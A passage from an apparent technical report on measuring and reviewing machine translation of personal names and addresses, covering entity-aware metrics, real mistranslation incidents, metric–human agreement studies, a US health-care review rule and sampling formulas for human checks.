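weight of a word outside names = 1 - e^(-tf·idf)
weight of a word in a name     = 1 + PE / Z
```

tf·idf is high for a word that is frequent in one sentence but rare in the others, so common words lose the most weight. PE is the total weight that words outside names lose, and Z is the number of words in names, among which the metric shares that weight. According to Li and colleagues, names make up about 6% of the words in newswire and 3% in web documents. If every word outside names lost a fifth of its weight, each word in a name would weigh 4.1 in newswire and 7.5 in web documents, and names would carry roughly a quarter of the total weight. A further penalty lowers the score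 when the output has too many or too few words in names.

Li and colleagues used name-aware BLEU to compare an ordinary Chinese–English system with one that handled names separately. On one set of forum posts, the share of correct names rose from 73.9% to 77.7% and name-aware BLEU from 18.6 to 19.7, while ordinary BLEU fell from 17.3 to 16.9. Across seven test sets, the changes in BLEU were not statistically significant, but the gains in name accuracy, name-aware BLEU and even TER were. Three bilingual readers also preferred the new system, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that name-aware BLEU follows human judgement. With two systems, however, this shows only that the one the readers preferred also had the higher name-aware BLEU score.

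Liang and colleagues tried a simpler version that gives matching names four times the usual weight. Across seven languages translated into English, its average correlation with human ratings of whole systems was 0.908, compared with 0.893 for ordinary BLEU, though it did worse for Gujarati and Kazakh.

Name-aware BLEU would give no extra weight to a house number in an address, because Li and colleagues marked only people, organisations, and places such as countries and cities. Any weighted score also combines names with the rest of the wording, so the penalties for enough harmless synonyms can outweigh the penalty for a wrong surname.

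### Matching names without a reference

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2020), in *KoBE*, avoid the reference and compare the output with the source. Their software finds the names and other entities in both texts and links each one to an entry in Google's Knowledge Graph, a large multilingual database. If "Köln" in the source and "Cologne" in the output lead to the same entry, they match. With s for the number of entities in the source and c for the number in the output:

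```
recall  = matching entities / s
penalty = 1                if c < 2s
penalty = exp(1 - c/(2s))  if c ≥ 2s

KoBE    = recall × penalty
```

KoBE accepts any spelling that its database lists, and a mistake in a reference translation can't affect its score. In tests on the systems entered at WMT in 2019, it agreed with human ratings of overall quality better than any other metric that doesn't use a reference in 9 of 18 language pairs, and better than BLEU in four.

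KoBE depends on how well the software recognises names in each language. If the software misses a name in the source, the score leaves that name out. If it misses one in the output, the score counts a correct translation as an error. The software worked best in English, and KoBE's correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.93 for translation into English but from −0.34 to 0.90 for translation out of it. The bigger problem for an office with customers is that a knowledge base covers well-known people and places, and most people who receive letters have no entry.

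### How a name score can mislead

The simplest failure is that a translation can contain the right name but use it wrongly or in the wrong place. In *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard*, Bae, Kil and colleagues (2026) cite a 2021 demonstration in which a "cheating" system appended each required term to the end of its output. A score that only tests whether terms are present gives such a system full credit. If a translation wrongly sends the form to Anna Huber at number 41 and then adds "Maria Keller 14", NEE counts every required name and number as present. Developers have no reason to cheat like this, but a system that mistranslates a name and leaves the original in brackets after it gets the same credit. KoBE's penalty for extra entities starts only when the output has twice as many as the source, while Li and colleagues' penalty applies to any surplus.

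A presence test also ignores each name's role in the sentence. "Anna Huber owes Maria Keller 500 euros" contains the same names as "Maria Keller owes Anna Huber 500 euros", so NEE, M-ETA and KoBE give both sentences the same score.

Bae and colleagues measured a less visible problem, in which the same list of names is used to translate and to score. They studied machine translation of the *Seungjeongwon Ilgi*, the journal of Korea's royal secretariat for 1623 to 1910, written in Chinese characters. Software recognised names in the source, looked up their Korean readings and added them to the prompt with an instruction to use them exactly. In one example, it supplied "Chim-yeol" for an official named Sim-yeol. An answer key from the same software would count "Chim-yeol" as correct.

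Experts had separately tagged the names in these texts, so Bae and colleagues could score the same translations in three ways. For the model Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Names that count | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Names the software supplied | 94.4 |
| All names the experts tagged | 76.5 |
| Names the experts tagged but the software did not supply | 34.8 |

Bae and colleagues overstate the gap when they conclude that the figure a developer would normally report is 2.7 times the true one. The 34.8% covers only the names for which the model had no help, and the answer key for those names agreed with the human translation just 70.1% of the time, so some correct names were marked wrong. The software's readings agreed with the human translation 97.8% of the time, so most of the improvement was real and cases like Chim-yeol were few.

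The more useful comparison is between 94.4% and 76.5%. The software supplied only 363 of the 527 names the experts had tagged. An answer key built from its list leaves out the other 31%, which the system is most likely to get wrong. In the main comparison, supplying some names did not improve any of the four models' accuracy on the rest. Bae and colleagues advise archives to build the answer key from a separate resource and to report results for supplied and unsupplied names separately.

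A key from the same resource can also penalise a better system. The strongest of the four models sometimes wrote the correct reading despite the instruction, which counted as an error under the key. Scoring with this key instead of the wording of the human translation lowered that model's score by 6.8 points and the weakest model's by 1.7.

### Asking questions about the translation

Questions can test what a translation says about a name. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) introduces such a check for people who can't read the target language. A language model writes three or four questions about each source text and answers them from that text. A program then translates the output back into the source language, and the model answers the same questions from that version. If the answers differ, the translation may be wrong. The question "Who owes the money?" would expose the swap between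 Maria Keller and Anna Huber.

Ki and colleagues first inserted errors into translations of English texts about COVID-19. The word overlap between the two sets of answers averaged 0.815 for misspellings, which they class as minor, and 0.496 for words with a changed meaning. They did not test names separately. The difference was much smaller in real biomedical translations with errors marked by professionals, where the overlap averaged 0.736 for the mildest grade of error and 0.688 for critical errors.

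They also used the answers to decide whether to accept or reject each of these translations. The decisions agreed with the professionals' annotations 75.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best competing metric. However, a cruder rule with a rejection threshold of five differing answers reached 74.2%. Translations had an average of only 3.4 questions each, so that rule can't have rejected many. The question-based check may therefore have done little better than accepting almost every translation.

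Back-translation can hide errors in names by undoing them. If a system translates "Frau Schneider hat angerufen" as "The tailor phoned", translating that back gives "Der Schneider hat angerufen". The answers to "Who phoned?" are then "Frau Schneider" and "der Schneider", which look almost the same. A literal Korean version of *Night at the Museum* would also translate back into the correct English title. Ki and colleagues thought a good system was unlikely to hide errors in this way, which is plausible for ordinary words but less so for names.

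The questions can also miss the error. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025), which applies the method to whole paragraphs, describes questions that did not cover the mistake or that repeated it, and answers that the text did not support. A developer who cares about names can avoid some of these failures by choosing the questions in advance, such as who should receive the form and at what house number.

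### Checking addresses

A program can check an address more strictly than a name in running text, because it can apply a separate rule to each part. For the German address from earlier (Anna Schneider, Lindenstraße 14, Hinterhaus, 50674 Köln, Deutschland), the program first splits the source and the output into the same parts, then makes three checks.

The program starts by comparing the house number and the postcode character by character. It should treat both as text, since "14a" contains a letter and the Dresden postcode 01067 would lose its leading zero if stored as a number. This comparison always catches 14 mistranslated as 41, and it needs no reference translation or language model. If the target language uses different digits, the program has to convert them first.

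Next, it looks up the place names in a list of accepted forms, such as "Köln" or "Cologne" for the city, "Germany" for the country, and "Lindenstraße" or "Lindenstrasse" for the street. The list must suit the language pair. Kim and colleagues found that simple rules for detecting name errors did not carry over from one pair to another.

Finally, the program looks up both addresses on a map service and compares the locations. Looking up only the output could miss an error, because there may well be a house at Lindenstraße 41 too. The comparison can also catch cases where two towns with the same name were confused, which the list check would miss.

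| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| House number and postcode | Changed, missing or swapped digits | A wrong street, town or recipient |
| List of place names | A wrong town or country, a translated street name | A different town with the same name; places not on the list |
| Map lookup of both addresses | An address that leads elsewhere | Misspellings that the map service corrects; a missing "Hinterhaus" |

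None of these checks covers Anna Schneider's name. If both languages use the same alphabet, the program can require an exact copy, but for Russian or Japanese it needs a list of accepted spellings or a person who can read the script. The checks also miss addresses assigned to the wrong person. If a letter contains the sender's and recipient's addresses and the system swaps them, both addresses are still correct and exist on the map. To catch the swap, the program needs a record of which address belongs to whom in the source and must compare each with its counterpart in the output.

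## When must people read the output before a system is put to use?

People have to read the output when a wrong name could do serious harm and the person relying on the translation can't spot the error. Bilingual readers can check a sample before release to estimate how often the system gets names wrong, or they can check every translation before anyone acts on it. A sample is enough for some uses but not for court papers, because a system that gets 99 names in 100 right may still harm the person whose name it gets wrong.

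### What wrong names have cost

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, began using Google's translation software in 2020 to subtitle its live English broadcasts in other languages. On 10 February 2025, the Chinese subtitles for a report on China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States used the Chinese name for the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025), a copy of an article in The Japan News, quotes two of the subtitles, "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands". An employee noticed, and NHK ended the service in all nine languages the same day. Its president said the translations had proved unstable and that NHK urgently needed its own AI translation system.

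NHK had told viewers that the subtitles were automatic and might be incomplete. According to the AI Incident Database's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025), NHK found similar mistakes when it checked the previous week's subtitles, so the wrong name had probably appeared for days before anyone at NHK noticed.

Most Chinese readers would recognise "Diaoyu", since it is the usual name in China. It would probably count as correct in an entity score whose answer key comes from a general database, and it would lower the BLEU score only if the reference translator had followed NHK's usage. Only someone who knows that usage can tell that the name is wrong for NHK.

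Facebook made a cruder error in January 2020, when its software translated the name of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, from Burmese into English as "Mr. Shithole" during his visit to Myanmar. The mistranslation appeared throughout a statement on the official page of Aung San Suu Kyi, who led the country's government, and a local headline became "Dinner honors president shithole". The Wire's *Facebook Says Technical Error Caused Vulgar Translation of Chinese Leader's Name* (2020), a Reuters report, gives the company's explanation that its Burmese database did not contain Xi's name, so the system guessed. Google's translation software did not make the same mistake. Facebook apologised and said it had fixed the fault.

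In a comment on Language Log's *President Shithole* (2020), the linguist Julian Wheatley suggested that the system produced this translation because the three syllables of the name in Burmese sound much like two words for excrement and one for the anus. Even with the name of one of the most famous people in the world, the system made the same kind of error as translating the surname in "Frau Schneider" as "tailor".

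In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, wrote in Kannada that he had paid his last respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi. Instagram's English version, quoted in Orie's CNN report *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister's death*, began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday multilingual star, senior actress B." and put the rest of her name in a new sentence. Siddaramaiah's office asked Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, to suspend Kannada translation until it was reliable. Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem. According to NDTV's *Meta Apologises After Facebook's Auto-Translation Declared Siddaramaiah Dead*, the office said Meta had acknowledged an error by its translation model.

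The translation reports the wrong person's death, but both people's names are in the output, so a program that only looked for names would have found little wrong. The full stop after the initial "B" may have caused the system to end the sentence there. The repaired version has no full stop after the "B", but it is still wrong because in it the dead actress "paid his last respects".

The evidence on asylum papers is weaker. In 2023, Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported critics' claims that translation apps had turned names into months of the year in US asylum cases, but the article gives no example. The error is plausible because some names are also months. Asad, for example, is a man's name in Afghanistan and a month in the Afghan calendar.

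The article also describes the case of a Brazilian it calls Carlos, who cannot read and dictated his asylum application to a tablet in a Californian detention centre. The machine translation sent to the court had the wrong names for his city and state. Samara Zuza, a translator who later worked with him, thinks the errors in the application led to the rejection of his first attempts to get released, though nothing from the court confirms this. He spent six months in detention. Ariel Koren, the founder of Zuza's organisation, Respond Crisis Translation, told Rest of World that asylum applicants often have "small technicalities" held against them, and a wrong city could easily be treated as one.

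News organisations report mistranslations of presidents' names but seldom report misaddressed letters, so these cases don't show how common such errors are. Reading a sample before release would probably have caught NHK's error, because an editor there would have thought to test the Senkaku Islands. It would have caught Facebook's error only if the sample had included Xi's name. Reading a sample would not have been enough for Carlos, who needed someone to read his own application.

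### How often scores and people agree

The largest studies of whether a developer can do without human readers come from Microsoft. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) used 2.3 million human ratings of sentences from 4,380 systems, which Microsoft had collected between 2018 and 2021. For each comparison, paid bilingual annotators rated about 500 sentences from each system, marking each translation from 0 to 100 against the source without seeing the reference. The researchers then counted, for 3,344 pairs of systems, how often each metric ranked the two systems in the same order as the human ratings did.

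| Metric | All pairs (%) | Pairs with a significant difference (%) | Pairs with the clearest difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 74.6 | 88.2 | 94.6 |
| TER | 75.6 | 89.2 | 96.2 |
| chrF | 75.6 | 89.5 | 96.2 |
| COMET | 83.4 | 96.5 | 99.2 |

The second column covers the 1,717 pairs in which the human ratings differed significantly, and the third covers the 1,176 in which chance was least likely to explain the difference. BLEU ranked the two systems in the opposite order from people in a quarter of all pairs. Some of these disagreements mean little, because the systems were about equally good and people could have ranked them in either order. But in 203 of the pairs with a significant difference, BLEU gave the higher score to the system that people had rated lower. In half of those, the BLEU scores differed by at least 1.3 points, a gap that many developers would have trusted.

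How often the metrics ranked systems as people did also depended on the kind of text. For systems that translated parliamentary discussions, BLEU gave the same ranking as people in 61.5% of 78 pairs, TER in 70.5% and COMET in 93.6%. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that string metrics such as BLEU and TER can't match the broken sentences of speech to a fluent reference.

### What reliance on BLEU did to decisions

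If a new version of a system had a better BLEU score than the old one, Microsoft had people rate both. Otherwise, the developers dropped the new version. Kocmi and colleagues compared pairs filtered this way with unfiltered pairs, namely Microsoft's systems and those of other companies. In every pair, the human ratings of the two systems differed significantly.

| Pairs | Number | BLEU right (%) | TER right (%) | COMET right (%) |
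|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of a Microsoft system | 161 | 99.4 | 95.7 | 98.1 |
| A Microsoft system and another company's | 246 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 98.4 |

BLEU was the most accurate metric for Microsoft's own versions and one of the less accurate ones elsewhere. The researchers conclude that the filter had removed versions that people would have preferred. In their abstract, they go further and blame the sole use of BLEU for bad deployment decisions, but they admit later in the paper that the evidence is indirect. The filter let through only versions with a better BLEU score, so BLEU was bound to be right whenever people preferred the new version. Nobody rated the versions that the developers had dropped, so the number of good ones is unknown.

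Such a filter could easily remove a system that translates names better. In the experiment by Modrzejewski and colleagues, the German system that matched the most names scored half a BLEU point lower than the one that matched the fewest. A developer who kept only the system with the highest BLEU score would have dropped the one that matched the most names before anyone read its output.

BLEU can even penalize human correction. In a 2005 evaluation of translation from Arabic into English, judges ranked one of seven entries first, but its BLEU score ranked sixth. Callison-Burch and colleagues explain that it was the only entry people had worked on. English speakers had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. BLEU scores accounted for 87% of the variation in the judges' marks for meaning among the other six entries, but for only 14% once this one was included.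 An office that adds human review to its translations should therefore not use BLEU to judge whether the review helps.

The human ratings in *To Ship or Not to Ship* are also limited, because annotators gave each sentence a single mark and could not flag a critical error. A wrong surname might lower the mark by a few points or by fifty. The paper's comparisons of model versions left out additional steps such as rule-based matching of names. A product that includes those steps may handle names better or worse than the model alone, so people should read the output of the finished product.

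### How large a difference people notice

In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi and colleagues estimated thresholds for BLEU and other metrics, but they did not test TER. The table gives the difference in points needed for each level of agreement with people. COMET scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Metric | 60% agreement | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.78 | 1.39 | 2.34 | never |
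| chrF | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET-22 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Judged by the same thresholds, a learned metric also helps little with rare errors in names. Amrhein and Sennrich found that replacing a name lowered a sentence's score by 0.212 under the 2020 version of COMET, or 21.2 points on the scale used here. Ten such sentences in a thousand would lower the average by 0.21 points. For that version, agreement with people is no better than chance when scores differ by 0.08 points, and only 55% when they differ by 0.36. Agreement reaches 70% at a difference of 1.29 points, which would require wrong names in about 61 of the 1,000 sentences, compared with at least 82 for BLEU.

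A significance test doesn't solve the problem. Kocmi and colleagues gradually enlarged a test set and found that the difference between two systems stayed about the same while its statistical significance increased. With enough sentences, a difference too small for anyone to notice becomes statistically significant.

Agreement was also lower for newer systems. BLEU ranked 73.9% of pairs correctly in the evaluations from 2019 to 2021, but only 61.3% in those from 2022 and 2023. COMET-Kiwi's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 74.5%. The researchers suggest several reasons, including that newer systems are closer in quality and that the later tests covered more kinds of text. Almost none of the systems were large language models, so the thresholds may not hold for the systems developers now choose between. Even GPT-4.1, the best evaluator of whole systems at WMT in 2025, did not always match human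 judgments.

### The case for relying on scores alone

Human ratings take far more work than automatic scores. Each comparison of two systems in *To Ship or Not to Ship* took about 1,000 ratings from five annotators. One set of 333 comparisons, with three systems in each, took almost 530,000 ratings over three years. A developer who tries dozens of versions in a week can't wait for people to rate each one, but a program can score them all in minutes.

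Scores are also fairly reliable for large differences between similar systems, such as a gain of two BLEU points from one version to the next. For the clearest differences in the Microsoft data, COMET's rankings matched people's on more than 99% of system pairs. Some of the remaining disagreements may be due to human error.

These are good reasons to use scores during development, and to release a system on scores alone where errors do little harm, as when a traveller wants the gist of a restaurant review. They don't justify relying on scores for names, because all these agreement figures concern overall quality. Kocmi and colleagues themselves say that only human evaluation can guarantee an improvement.

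### A legal duty to review

US law already requires people to check some machine translations. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services' *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) set out rules under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health care. One provision, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), concerns machine translation by hospitals, insurers and other bodies that the rules cover. A qualified human translator must review the translation if any of these conditions is met:

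- the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

The provision was still in force in July 2026, according to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

Under the rule, whether a person must check a translation depends on what the text is for. A hospital therefore can't avoid the check by showing that its system has a high BLEU or COMET score, which the rule doesn't mention, or by reading only a sample before release. A letter telling a patient where to go for an operation would almost certainly need checking, because a wrong address could keep the patient from treatment. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*, a commentary for lawyers, points out that the rule does not ban machine translation.

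The department's reasons are partly out of date. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* quotes the department's finding that every study it had reviewed reported error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". Those studies predate today's language models, which may make far fewer errors. But the department also argued that inaccurate translations could still have serious consequences despite improvements in the technology, and a lower error rate doesn't make the remaining errors less serious.

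The rule covers only health programmes, so it would not have helped Carlos or Siddaramaiah. Organisations outside health care can still use the rule's three conditions as a starting point.

### Deciding how much to read

Where no law decides the matter, an office can compare the cost of reading a translation with the harm that reading prevents:

```
value of reading one text = p × d × (1 - n) × C

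p = share of texts with a wrong name or address
d = share of those errors that a reviewer catches
n = share that the recipient would notice in time anyway
C = cost of an error that nobody notices
```

Suppose a reviewer needs 20 seconds to compare the names and address in a letter with the source. At €45 an hour, that costs €0.25. If the reviewer catches 90% of errors, some invented figures give:

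| Text | p | n | C | Value of reading one text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer letter, many errors | 1% | 0.5 | €200 | €0.90 |
| Customer letter, few errors | 0.1% | 0.5 | €200 | €0.09 |
| Court notice, few errors | 0.1% | 0 | €20,000 | €18.00 |

The office should have someone read every customer letter in the first case. In the second case, reading a sample and running automatic checks is enough. The office should also have someone read every court notice, even though errors in the notices are just as rare as in the second case.

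Neither BLEU nor COMET can measure p. Entity accuracy comes closer, but it is measured on the names in a test set, which may be much easier or harder than the office's own. So unless C is trivial, people have to read at least one sample of the system's output on real texts before release.

An office weighing the risk of errors should count the harm to the person named as well as its own expenses. If it counts only its expenses, it will value a misdirected letter at the price of a second stamp, even if the recipient misses a court date. Some harms, such as months in detention, can't sensibly be given a monetary value, and when an error could cause one, someone should read every text.

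A reader's chance of noticing an error depends on what the reader knows and how plausible the error is. "Mr. Shithole" was too absurd for anyone to mistake for the president's name. A report that a politician in his seventies has died is believable, and Siddaramaiah's office complained that many users might not realise they were reading an automatic translation. A wrong house number looks as plausible as the right one. If an asylum seeker knows no English and the official knows only English, neither can check the translation against the source. A notice like NHK's warns readers of possible errors but doesn't show where they are.

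Rare names raise p. A name is rare if the system has seldom seen it in the language it translates from, even if the person is famous, as Facebook's error shows. A developer can look up well-known names in a database and add the missing ones. An office writing to the public can't do this as easily, because most of its customers aren't in any database, so it should assume that the system has never seen their names.

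A change of script raises p further, because the system can't simply copy the name. It also makes checking harder, because a program can no longer require an exact copy. The difficulty of copying may be one reason names made up a much larger share of the errors from Hebrew into English than from English into Spanish in the WMT annotations. Burmese and Kannada both have their own scripts, and Chinese subtitles need characters for every place name. Names can also go wrong when the languages share an alphabet, as Portuguese and English do. Carlos dictated his application, so his app had to recognise the city and state from speech before it could copy them.

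Close scores are another reason for people to read the output, because they can't show even which system is better overall. Systems with nearly equal scores can also differ greatly in how well they translate names, as the SemEval results showed. If one system is a later version of the other and they are more than about two BLEU points apart, the developer can usually trust the ranking and have people read only the better system's output. For unrelated systems, a gap of that size means little, and people should read the output of both.

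## How should people check names and addresses?

Reviewers should compare each name in the output with the source, and the developer should count wrong names separately from other errors. An average score from human readers hides rare errors in names, much as BLEU does. Reviewers also miss some errors, so they need to check more names than they would if they caught every error.

### Reviewers need the source

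Someone who can read the source should check names and addresses against it, because a translation can read well and still get them wrong. For example, "Please send the signed form to Anna Huber at 41 Linden Street" is a good sentence even if the source has Maria Keller at number 14. A reference translation is a poor substitute for the source because it may also contain wrong names.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared WMT's 2020 human ratings with ratings by professional translators. For Chinese–English, WMT had used crowd workers, who compared each output with a human reference and did not see the Chinese. They ranked a second human translation last of nine entries. Six professionals who had the whole source document ranked it first of the same nine. The missing source doesn't fully explain the low ranking, because other crowd workers who saw the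 Chinese still ranked that translation seventh of ten. Reviewers need the source text and enough knowledge of both languages to use it.

### Two ways to mark errors

The professionals used MQM, marking each error's category, such as grammar or mistranslation, and its severity. Major errors may mislead the reader, while minor ones are noticeable but don't change the meaning. Freitag and colleagues set penalties of 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, 0.1 for minor punctuation errors and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. Raters mark at most five errors per segment.

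An office that uses this scheme to check names should have one category for all errors in names and addresses. The existing categories "name format" and "address format" cover names and addresses written in the wrong form, but a rater would probably mark a different person's name as a mistranslation. The office should also restore the severity "critical", which Freitag and colleagues dropped because its meaning depends on how people will use the text. An office that sends letters knows how they will be used, so it can rate a wrong recipient as critical.

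Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a lighter method, ESA, in *Error Span Annotation*. Reviewers mark each error as major or minor, without assigning a category, and then score the segment from 0 to 100. In a test on English–German translations, ESA took about 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM, and did not require training in MQM's categories. ESA doesn't record the type of error, so a developer who uses it has to add a tag for names.

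### Averages hide wrong names

Suppose a system gets ten names wrong in 1,000 segments, and raters mark each as a major error:

```
10 × 5 points / 1,000 segments = 0.05 points per segment
```

In the English–German ratings that Freitag and colleagues collected, the strictest of the six raters gave an average of 2.45 points and the most lenient 1.69. That difference is 15 times as large as the 0.05-point effect of the ten names. Having the same people rate both systems partly cancels it out, but harmless differences in style can still outweigh the effect of the names.

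A larger penalty makes the errors more visible. The original MQM standard recommends 100 points for a critical error and 10 for a major one, so the ten names would add one point per segment to the average. But 100 major errors would add the same amount, so readers can't tell from the average which kind occurred.

ESA scores have the same problem. When Kocmi and colleagues planted a serious error in a segment, its average score fell from 79.5 to 52.6. If a wrong name lowered a segment's score by as much, wrong names in ten of 1,000 segments would lower a system's average by 0.27 points. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined eight English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 evaluation. On its sample, WMT's ESA scores for seven of the eight ranged from 85.6 to 90.5, and the differences among those seven were not statistically significant.

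Popov and colleagues also had 13 professional translators mark errors and score each segment. The number of mistranslations in a segment correlated at −0.51 with its overall score, and the number of name errors at only −0.18. Name errors were about nine times rarer, which probably explains part of the gap. Either way, a good overall score is weak evidence that the names are right.

The developer should report how many names were checked and how many were wrong, and set a limit on wrong names that every release must meet. A better average style score should not offset errors that send letters to the wrong house.

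### What reviewers miss

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure what reviewers miss, because the researchers know where the errors are. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, so that one sentence about a meeting ended in "squirrels tense". Reviewers marked the nonsense in 76% of cases with MQM and 56% with ESA. ESA reviewers gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases, so some may have noticed the nonsense without marking it. Someone reading for sense is much less likely to notice a wrong house number than random words.

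The time and skill of the reviewers also make a large difference. Popov and colleagues compared three groups on the same English–Russian translations:

| Reviewers | Median time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Share of the translators' errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 21% |
| In-house bilingual reviewers | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 52% |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | – |

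The first two groups both used ESA, so the method doesn't explain the gap between them. The 21% figure probably understates how many wrong names WMT's annotators found, because about two-fifths of the professional translators' marks concerned fluency. The translators also missed errors, as their marks covered only 65% of those the in-house reviewers had marked.

A second reading finds many errors that the first one missed. For Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, professional raters went back over news translations that they or a colleague had already marked. The percentages are relative to the number of errors marked the first time:

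| Second reading | Chinese–English: removed | Chinese–English: added | English–German: removed | English–German: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater | 10.9% | 30.1% | 10.2% | 41.0% |
| Another rater | 25.3% | 59.2% | 20.9% | 54.6% |

We can estimate from these averages how much the first reading found. Of every 100 errors that a Chinese–English rater marked, the same rater kept about 89 on a second reading and added 30 more. The first reading had therefore found about 75% of the final list. The same calculation gives 69% for English–German, and between 56% and 59% when another rater did the second reading. A third reading might lower these figures. They cover all kinds of error, and a reviewer who looks only at names may well do better, but an assumed catch rate of 80% looks optimistic in comparison.

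### Help from AI

A language model can mark likely errors before the reviewer starts. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan tested this with GPT-4 and ESA in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024). The number of marked errors per segment rose from 0.45 to 1.63, and most of the additional marks came from the model, which had suggested 1.51 per segment. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but the time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds.

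Reviewers who see the model's marks may stop looking for errors it left unmarked, and the evidence on this is mixed. In this test, they marked 71% of the planted errors that the model had missed, compared with 56% for reviewers without help. But they gave the damaged version a lower score in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% without help.

Reviewers can also trust error marks too much. When Riley and colleagues added false error marks to existing ones, raters left an average of 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. One rater left 79% unchanged.

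Zouhar and colleagues estimate that skipping segments in which the model finds no errors would save almost a quarter of the budget and barely change the ranking of systems. An office checking names should not skip those segments, because rare name errors hardly affect a ranking and the model may miss some of them. It would be safer to have the software highlight every name in the source and require the reviewer to mark each one as right or wrong. These studies did not test that design, and today's models may find many more errors than GPT-4 did.

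### How many names to read

The number of names to read depends on how rare the errors are and how many of them reviewers catch. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error:

```
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p × d)

n = number of names to check, rounded up
p = share of names that are wrong
d = share of wrong names that a reviewer catches
```

| Share caught | Names to check if 1% are wrong | Names to check if 0.1% are wrong |
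|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 80% | 373 | 3,744 |
| 56%, as for planted errors under ESA | 534 | 5,349 |
| 21%, as for WMT's annotators | 1,426 | 14,264 |

If a perfect reviewer checks n names and finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 names. If the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, the limit rises to 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%, so 12 in every 1,000 names could still be wrong even if the reviewer finds no errors.

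A developer can estimate the catch rate by planting realistic errors, such as 41 for 14 or another customer's surname, and removing them after the review. One error per segment is sensible, since Kim and colleagues found that 87% of the reference segments with a marked name error had exactly one. The estimate will be rough. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%.

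### Which names to read

Checking a random sample of segments wastes much of the reviewers' time. If one segment in ten contains a single name and the rest contain none, they would have to read almost 3,000 segments to check 299 names. The developer should instead use software to pick out segments with names, and add some segments in which the software found none, because it can miss names.

An office should sample rare names separately. Suppose 10% of the names in its letters are rare, and the system gets 8% of those wrong but only 0.2% of the common ones. About 1% of all names are then wrong. A random sample of 299 names would include only about 30 rare ones. With a separate sample, a reviewer who catches every error needs to check only 36 rare names for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The office should report the two error rates separately, because the rate for rare names alone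 would greatly overstate the overall error rate.

These calculations assume that the errors are independent. A letter often repeats the same name, and the system may repeat the same mistake, so a reviewer learns little more from thirty mentions of Graz than from one. The sample should consist of different names from many documents. Freitag and colleagues found that covering more documents also helps when measuring overall quality. In simulations with 900 ratings, scores for whole systems were more accurate when the ratings covered more documents, with only three consecutive sentences from each.

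### When a name has several correct forms

Reviewers also need a rule for what counts as wrong. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) measured agreement between professional annotators who marked the same translations independently. It used an F1 score, which is 1 if two annotators always mark overlapping errors of the same category and 0 if they never do. On texts in 70 language pairs, the score was 0.29 for mistranslations but only 0.05 for name formats. The four language models tested scored at most 0.02 on name formats. Some annotators may have noticed the same wrong name but put it in different categories, which is another reason to have a single category for names. Errors in address formats were too rare to measure.

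People can disagree about how to translate a company name because a correct translation may keep either its meaning or its sound. Zhang, Hirasawa and colleagues (2020), in *Translation of New Named Entities from English to Chinese*, asked two annotators to rate the Chinese names of 338 companies listed in New York. The annotators scored each name out of five for fluency, for sounding like the English and for keeping its meaning. Apple's Chinese name is the word for the fruit, so it scored 5 for meaning and 1 for pronunciation. The chemical company Celanese has a Chinese name that imitates the sound, so it scored 1 for meaning and 5 for pronunciation. Blackstone has two correct Chinese names, one that means "black stone" and one that sounds like the English.

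Zhang and colleagues added the fluency score to the higher of the other two, to avoid penalising either approach. With these detailed rules, the annotators' agreement beyond chance was between 0.62 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect. When a translation model produced its own Chinese names for the companies, the correlation between BLEU and the human scores was only 0.12, mainly because most names had a BLEU score of zero whether or not they were good.

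But these ratings measure how well someone has made up a name, not whether readers will recognise the company. The model's version of Zoetis, a maker of animal medicines, got full marks for pronunciation but shares no character with the company's actual Chinese name, so a customer might not know which company had written to them.

Popov and colleagues gave their translators a rule closer to what an office needs. An error in a European name is usually minor if readers can still recognise who or what it refers to, and major if they can't. Ignoring an established translation is normally a major error. An office could extend this as follows:

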